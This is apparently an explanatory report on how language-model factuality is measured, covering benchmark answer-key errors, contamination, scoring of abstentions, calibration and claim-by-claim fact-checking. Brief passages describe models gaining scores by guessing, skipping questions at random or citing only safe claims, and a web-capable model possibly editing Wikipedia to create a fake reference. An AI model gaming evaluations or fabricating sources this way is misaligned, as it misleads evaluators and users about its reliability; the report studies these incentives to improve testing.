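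Gema and colleagues also show that model rankings change when flawed questions are excluded. In virology, a large Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to first, but the differences in score were small. It had originally scored only three points below the leader, and on the 43 questions that remained, a single answer separated first place from fifth.

The errors in HLE may matter more. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An agent called Crow compared the stored answers with published research, and independent experts helped review them. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and that the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

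The HLE team then had experts check a similar set of biology, chemistry and health questions. In September 2025, it reported that the experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single expert's objection counted as a dispute. The results of the two checks differ partly because they used different rules for counting an answer as wrong. A perfect model might therefore score only 70% to 82% on these subjects. These figures don't apply to the whole exam, in which mathematics is the largest subject.

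The way the makers selected questions probably raised the error rate. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong stored answer, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter removes the 76 sound questions that models answered correctly and keeps 19. It also keeps all 5 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up 5 of the remaining 24, or 21%. Expert review was supposed to catch them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

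The filter also favoured trick questions. One HLE question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. Metacelsus, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, took this as a sign that contributors had chosen "gotchas" over depth.

### What changes when the format changes

In some MMLU subjects, the right answers are spread unevenly across the four letters. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found that D is right 41 times out of 100 in college chemistry. A program that always chose D would have scored 15 points higher than the largest GPT-3 in that subject. The same paper found that reordering the options, or changing the method for reading off a model's choice, could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking, even though the questions tested the same facts.

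Another weakness of these exams is that a model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues, who had found shortcuts in TruthfulQA this way, trained the same small model to answer other exams without seeing the questions. It got 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and they were apparently easy to tell from the real answers. Without the special training, the small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

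Chandak and colleagues recommend an alternative called answer matching, which removes the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference answer. The researchers first tried this on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check reliably. They measured how well each method's verdicts agreed with the program's using Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

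| Method | Agreement with the correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| A small model compares the written answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| A much larger model judges the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| A program compares the probabilities of options that the model never sees listed | 0.07 |

Of the scoring errors in ordinary multiple choice, 85% gave the model credit for problems it could not solve when it had to write the answer itself.

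MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, so people had to grade the responses from four leading models, with the help of web search and calculators. The models that were best at matching responses to reference answers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Because the human graders also worked from the reference answers, this agreement is good evidence that a model can apply an answer key as a person would, but not that the key is right.

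Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% without the answer options, and the best model tested got 60%. Removing the options also changed the MMLU-Pro ranking, where R1-Distill Llama 70B, an open model, dropped and several of OpenAI's chat models rose. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options.

More than half of the questions examined did not suit the method because they were too vague without their options or had several good answers. Science and mathematics were overrepresented among the rest. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get the matcher to mark a vague answer or a list of possible answers as correct.

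### Contamination

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall the answer without being able to answer a similar question. Researchers call this contamination, and MMLU is especially exposed to it because its questions were on public websites before the benchmark existed.

A developer can look for contamination by searching the training data for long strings of words from the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but a model that fails may have seen it too, since it may retain the answer without the exact wording of the question.

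Errors in the answer key can also help show whether a model has memorised a test, because knowledge alone should not lead it to a wrong stored answer. Gema and colleagues found that models generally did worse on MMLU's faulty questions than on its sound ones, but did as well or better on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic. They suggest that the models may have memorised these questions. Another possible explanation in law is that some questions are faulty only because they don't mention that US law applies, so a model that assumes it does can get the stored answer without having memorised it.

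The most direct check is to compare scores on public questions with scores on new or secret ones of equal difficulty. HLE has a private set for this purpose. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* also describes removing questions that models got right only with web search and whose answers a person could easily find online.

OpenAI compared models' scores on a test of hacking skill with their scores on a new test built from software flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original test but 39% on the new one, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The main difficulty with this method is making the two tests equally hard. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

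### What an exam score can support

Exams remain popular for good reasons. Anyone can give a new model the same questions on the day of its release, score it with the same key and repeat the test later, without hiring raters. Many faults in an exam distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves, since an error in the answer key lowers the score of every model that knows the right answer, and guessing raises the scores of all weak models. Even Chandak and colleagues grant that multiple-choice tests reliably measure how well a model answers multiple-choice questions.

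Large score differences are therefore informative. Guessing and wrong answer keys could not have produced the rise on GPQA from 39% to 92%, and scores also rose steeply on HLE, which has different questions and mostly written answers. We can reasonably conclude that newer models can answer many more expert questions. But when two models are a few points apart, reordering the answer options or changing how refusals are scored may reverse their ranking.

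A high average doesn't show that a model will give the same answer every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using easy questions grouped into families of four variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. Most of the errors involved reading images, so the gap may be smaller for purely factual questions.

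Exam scores are also weak evidence about work that has no answer key, such as advising a patient or doing research. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's FrontierScience test of late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style questions with a single checkable answer but 25% on open-ended research tasks. Conversely, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest HLE score of the four models in OpenAI's comparison, yet it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best result of 240.

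## SimpleQA and the scoring of "I don't know"

TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as a truthful answer, while most exams give it zero, the same as a wrong answer. SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI, records wrong answers and abstentions separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a test of whether models "know what they know". The benchmark has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and models answer them in their own words.

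Human trainers wrote the questions and gave each one an answer and a link to a supporting web page. Every question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, so trainers wrote "which city" instead of "where". They checked replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed, or if all the trainers' sources came from one website.

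As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 and attributed 15 to mistakes by the grader and 13 to mistakes by the trainer. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, so they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. For example, one question asked for the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a Canadian exhibition, but it had appeared there in two years.

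### Three grades

A ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. The examples here are replies to a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk" |
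| Not attempted | Doesn't give the full answer, but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades. But the grades leave out how confident the model sounded, which is useful to know whether the answer is right or wrong.

In 2024 GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and skipped 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right, 28.9%, but also far fewer wrong, 36.1%, because it skipped 35%. To rank such models, Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They use the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two figures. The result is called the F-score:

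F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. GPT-4o scored 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0%.

The F-score still encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. Under the formula, less likely guesses also raise it, as long as their chance of being right is more than half the model's F-score. For GPT-4o, that threshold is 19%.

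### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The original had many repetitive questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and evened out the topics and types of answer. They also corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed, and removed many that relied on pages whose publishers restrict use by AI companies.

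Some of the repairs changed the grading. Numerical answers now have an acceptable range, so 8,333 is close enough to 8,282 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019. A reply that lists several possible answers without settling on one counts as not attempted.

Removing faulty questions made the test easier. Haas and colleagues made it harder again by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered wrongly, which left average scores almost unchanged. This selection may have affected the rankings. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. But the newer Gemini models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points, even though a Gemini model was also used in the selection, so the selection may not fully explain the other models' larger drops.

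Models that can search the web answer nearly all of SimpleQA's questions correctly, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model can recall without help.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary scoring encourages models to make things up. Suppose a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero. If a model's best answer has a probability q of being right, answering scores q points on average, which is better than abstaining even when q is tiny. For example, a model that guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it will outscore a model that abstains.

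Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up claims.

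The arithmetic is right, but it's harder to say how much of the problem the scoring causes. Kalai and colleagues themselves show that some false answers arise earlier, when a model is only learning to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear just once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for RLHF also often prefer confident replies to hedged ones. New benchmark rules would not remove that incentive to sound sure. And some developers have released models that abstain often, even though abstaining lowers the models' accuracy scores.

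### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability q of being right can then expect

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is more than zero when q(1 − t) is greater than (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. So it pays to answer only when confidence is above the threshold. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

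Even a very small penalty can change a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, gives these SimpleQA results for two of the company's small models:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. Per 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, with two more right and 49 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and the newer model scores 22 − 26L. These are equal when 2 = 49L, so the newer model wins if L is more than about 0.04. Because the published figures are rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, which is still very low.

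The newer model also seems to have skipped the questions it was more likely to get wrong. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini, yet it got almost as many right overall. If it had skipped as many questions at random, it would have lost about half of its correct answers.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added the scoring rule to each question, and the small GPT-5 model became more accurate than o4-mini. This is further evidence that the GPT-5 model's lower accuracy in the original comparison came from caution rather than from knowing less.

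They also tried a simple way to reduce false answers in four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

Stating the scoring rule changes what the test measures. People who use a chatbot rarely tell it how bad a mistake would be. A good score under stated rules shows that a model can adjust its caution when told to, but not how cautious it is in everyday use.

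### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It provides more detail than whether the model answers or abstains. To measure it, Wei and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 bands by stated confidence and checked what share of each band was right.

Researchers often summarise the gaps as the expected calibration error:

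ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, or 70%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, or 55%. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points.

A model that states the same confidence after every answer can have an error of zero, even though its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to trust.

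In Wei and colleagues' tests, answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but models consistently overstated their confidence. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and measured confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was close to perfectly calibrated. The same model can therefore look overconfident or well calibrated, depending on how the evaluator measures its confidence. Repeating the questions takes a lot of compute, and since Wei and colleagues grouped only replies with identical text, two ways of writing the same date would count as different answers.

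### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put a penalty into the main score of a new benchmark. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them, and people reviewed them. The prompt tells a model that it is better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly, though not how much a wrong answer costs. The score is

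100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer thus loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Scores range from −100 to 100, and partly correct answers and abstentions add no points.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but got about half wrong, so it scored about −10.

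These scores seem to measure something that general ability tests miss. Among open models, larger ones answered more questions correctly, but they weren't consistently better at declining to answer when they would have been wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored higher than several newer models that beat it on most other tests. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, which many benchmarks lack.

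Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis later ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the original question set, with a score of 44. In October 2026 it removed the questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Memorised questions probably don't explain much of the rise, because scores on the published and secret questions were almost identical on average across 86 models.

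Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 means that it also got about 22% of the questions wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore seems to recall more, while Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at not answering when it would be wrong.

### How much should a mistake cost?

Which of these two models scores higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses L points, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22L and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59 − 5L, so Fable 5.1 is ahead only when L is less than about half a point.

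No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Someone who can check an answer in seconds may prefer a model that always offers its best guess. Stating the penalty in the question lets evaluators test the same model at several thresholds, but they still have to decide which threshold matters to a given user.

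A penalty for wrong answers also lets a model do well by refusing to answer. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 on AA-Omniscience in 2025 and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues say that no model came close to this, and even the model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. Refusing every question would still score 0, but more models would score above that. The best models of late 2026 score so far above 0 that refusing every question would lower their scores substantially.

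Weaker models can still gain from skipping questions at random. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, o4-mini's SimpleQA score is −51. If it skipped half the questions at random, its score would rise to about −25, although it would be no better at identifying questions it would get wrong. Evaluators can catch this by checking the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly, which random skipping doesn't change.

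A model may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to what it knows. A three-grade scheme would also record Claude Fable 5's refusals of biology questions as "not attempted".

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is even easier to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. The lowest rate on an earlier version of the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything it couldn't answer. The rate can also be high for a model that is usually right. If a model gets 90 questions right and 8 wrong and skips 2, its hallucination rate is 80%, though it gave wrong answers to only 8% of the questions.

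### One number or several

Wei and colleagues argue that a single number is very useful even when it is imperfect, and anyone who has to choose one model must weigh accuracy against errors. A score that penalises wrong answers at least makes that weighting explicit. It works well when someone can estimate how bad a mistake would be, as a company might for a particular product.

Other ways of merging the results can lower a model's score for a right answer, which should never happen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that gets 68 questions out of 100 right, gets 22 wrong and skips 10 earns 10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 22/32), or 8.36 points, from these two parts. If it then answers one of the skipped questions correctly, its accuracy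 rises to 69%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 22/32 to 22/31, so its total falls slightly, to 8.35.

For a general comparison, it is better to publish the shares of right, wrong and skipped answers, so that readers can apply whatever penalty fits their use, as with o4-mini above. Calibration error should also be reported separately, because in a combined score good calibration could make up for missing knowledge.

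### Rare facts and ordinary questions

One SimpleQA question is whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Few users will ever ask this. Benchmarks tend to include such questions because evaluators look for ones that strong models get wrong, and models rarely miss well-known facts such as the capital of France. A model that declines to answer half of SimpleQA's questions may hardly ever need to abstain in ordinary use, so its SimpleQA results are weak evidence of how often it misleads people.

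*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a test that starts with questions many users have shown interest in. Wikipedia must support each answer, so a model has probably seen the fact in training. But the test's makers then kept only the questions that were difficult for models, so the final set is still not a fair sample of what people ask.

People also often want facts as part of a longer piece of writing. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 models the same factual questions on their own and as part of longer requests. The answers differed systematically. A model can give the right year for Einstein's birth when asked only for that, then get it wrong in an account of his life.

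## Checking long answers claim by claim

A language model's biography of Einstein may contain forty claims, some of them wrong. Grading the whole text as correct or incorrect would not show how many are wrong or which ones. Evaluators therefore split a long answer into separate claims, check each one against evidence, mark it as supported or unsupported, and combine the marks into a score. The score depends on which sources they accept as evidence and how they combine the marks.

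### Judging answers by their quotations

OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2021 with its web-searching model, WebGPT. The model copied passages from web pages and used them as references for an answer of about a paragraph. OpenAI asked raters to compare two answers at a time and check that trustworthy references supported them. Raters didn't have to research the facts themselves, which is difficult and often takes expertise. *WebGPT* explains that judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, and that raters agree with each other more often. Raters still had trouble spotting subtle made-up details.

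Training a model on such ratings rewards it for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references are a poor guide to the evidence as a whole. WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. For example, when given a TruthfulQA question about whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. WebGPT could only search and follow links, but its developers pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference.

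### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored each claim separately. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into short statements containing one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the splits. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Other annotators then looked for each claim in the English Wikipedia and marked it supported, unsupported or irrelevant. The score for one answer is

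FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answers, so declining a question does not lower it. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. All three also made more errors towards the end of a biography, a pattern that short factual questions cannot reveal.

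The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Other kinds of writing often don't meet them. In a medical answer, for example, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date for the drug's discovery, but both would lower the score by the same amount.

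A model can also score well by writing little. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it, so the reader can't tell how she became queen. Among the newer models they compared, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores, which did not reflect the extra information in GPT-4's biographies. GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT only 37.

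### F1@K

LongFact, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2024, asks for long answers on many topics and uses a score that also rewards fullness. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's claims that are supported, much as in FActScore. K is the number of supported claims the evaluator thinks a reader would want, and R is the fraction of K that the answer reaches. The last line is the harmonic mean of P and R, an average SimpleQA also uses. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

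Suppose one model gives a short answer with four claims, all supported, and another gives a longer answer with ten claims, eight of them supported.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 4 of 4 | 8 of 10 |
| FActScore | 100% | 80% |
| F1@K with K = 4 | 100% | 89% |
| F1@K with K = 5 | 89% | 89% |
| F1@K with K = 10 | 57% | 80% |

The short answer scores higher on FActScore, but the long one scores higher on F1@K whenever K is more than five. No single value of K is correct, since someone settling a bet needs fewer facts than someone writing a school essay. F1@K also counts all supported claims equally, so a model that has made fewer than K of them can raise its score by adding trivia.

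### Support and truth

Both formulas count supported claims, but a true claim may lack support. Perplexity's biography of Zamfir Arbore mentioned that he had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked this as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. Another seven were unsupported based on the whole page, often because it didn't mention something that it presumably would have if it were true. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which may well be true. The rest included subjective statements and annotators' mistakes. Perplexity's score of 71.5% therefore doesn't mean that the other 28.5% of its claims were false.

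Long answers are especially likely to contain claims that a given source can't confirm or refute. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, checked chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about public services against official sources. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026), the chatbots often gave long replies that went beyond the information on government websites, which made errors more likely. Some of the extra claims may have been true.

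Sources can also support false claims. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about rumours its staff were investigating. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor over the city's priorities. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A checker that accepts any web page as support would pass the claim about King Charles. Accepting only trusted sources would prevent that, but would also leave more true claims without support.

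A citation doesn't guarantee that a sentence is supported, either. In Perplexity's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones. In May 2026 the startup Forum AI reported that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors. The company graded the answers with an AI model it had built, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, so the finding depends on how reliable that model is.

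### Automatic checkers

Checking one biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4, so they built a program that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge whether each claim is true. They report an error of less than 2% in a system's overall score, not in the verdicts on single claims. If a checker wrongly passes 10 claims out of 100 and wrongly fails another 10, the overall score is exactly right even though 20 verdicts are wrong.

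In the tests, ChatGPT was better at judging single claims than a checker built on a small Llama model. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so it overestimated the scores of two of the three systems tested. The Llama checker's mistakes mostly cancelled out for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, where its scores were off by 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points, but its score for Perplexity was off by 9.9 points. No version of the checker kept its error below 2% for all three systems, so there is no good reason to expect such a small error with a new model.

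SAFE, the checker released with LongFact, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. It then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE uses only the short extracts on the results page, so it can miss support deep in a document, or accept a false claim because an ambiguous extract seems to confirm it.

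Fan and colleagues compared SAFE with two postgraduate students, who checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students judged whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. This took around ten hours because they first had to understand the academic papers. The table gives rates of agreement, including those for a more thorough checker that Fan and colleagues built.

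| | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE and the students' agreed labels | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| The new checker and the agreed labels | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The new checker's lead over SAFE in the last column amounts to about seven claims, which is weak evidence that it is better. SAFE's developers had described its performance as superhuman, but they had compared it with crowd workers, who are much easier to outperform than someone who reads the source carefully. On the harder of the two questions here, SAFE matched the students' agreed labels less often than the students matched each other.

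### HalluHard

LongFact has also become too easy. Fan and colleagues note that only about 1% of the claims OpenAI's GPT-5 models make on it are hallucinations, even without web search. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

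Except in programming, the checker picks out claims that come with a citation, finds the cited source, and downloads the web page or PDF. It then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. One model's answer included the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but SimpleQA excludes such questions, so the claim fails the second check.

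Programming answers rarely cite anything. There the checker reads the whole reply and looks for software packages or functions that don't exist.

These are the failure rates on questions about research papers:

| | Source fails the first check | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
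| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With web search, both models nearly stopped citing sources that the checker could not confirm, but the sources they cited still often didn't support their claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while the details are usually only in the full text. The models also couldn't open PDF files from their search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude's lower rate in the last column may be partly due to its sources, since it cited more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT cited more research papers.

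Search did not help everywhere. Opus 4.5 gave faulty programming answers slightly more often with search (29.0%) than without it (25.7%), and GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal questions with search. Both models are now about a year old, and newer ones probably do better, as GPT-5.2 did compared with GPT-5.

A model without web search has to cite papers from memory, and a true statement attached to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, so the 83.9% is not the share of Claude's claims that were false. The rate also leaves out claims without a citation, so a model could lower it by citing sources only for its safest claims. The checker can miss evidence too, because it keeps only about 1,500 words of the most relevant text from the sources it downloads.

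The checker judges five randomly chosen claims from each reply. Fan and colleagues fixed the number so that models that write at different lengths would be easier to compare. But as with FActScore, a model that includes only high-confidence claims will still score higher than one that attempts a fuller answer.

The three-turn design reveals errors that single questions would miss. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. On questions that called for citations, hallucinations became more common with each turn, probably because the models relied on their own earlier mistakes. In programming, they became less common because the follow-up questions were usually narrower.

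### Grading by journalists and fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers can notice things that a claim-by-claim checker isn't built to find, such as a missing caveat or an answer that changes from one day to the next. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports the first results of a larger project. For ten weeks the charity asked chatbots the same questions every day, and its staff scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. They used five criteria:

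- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence properly
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same across days and wordings
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

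Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. A common fault was to present one UK nation's rules as if they applied in all four. Each claim in such an answer might have a genuine official source.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several of their errors. When Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

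Another error came from correct figures. Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini subtracted the 2,316 who arrived in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the total included arrivals on 1 August. A checker that looked up the two figures would have found support for both. Full Fact's staff had to work out how Gemini reached its answer to see why it was wrong.

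Such work is slow, and 22 questions are too few to rank chatbots reliably. An error rate is even harder to calculate from the earlier trial with rumours. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the trial's first five months, but it asked about false claims circulating online, often before reliable reports on them existed. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later and cited Full Fact's own article, so the charity's work had changed the answers it was testing.

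The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on what audiences had searched for and were not chosen to be difficult. In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

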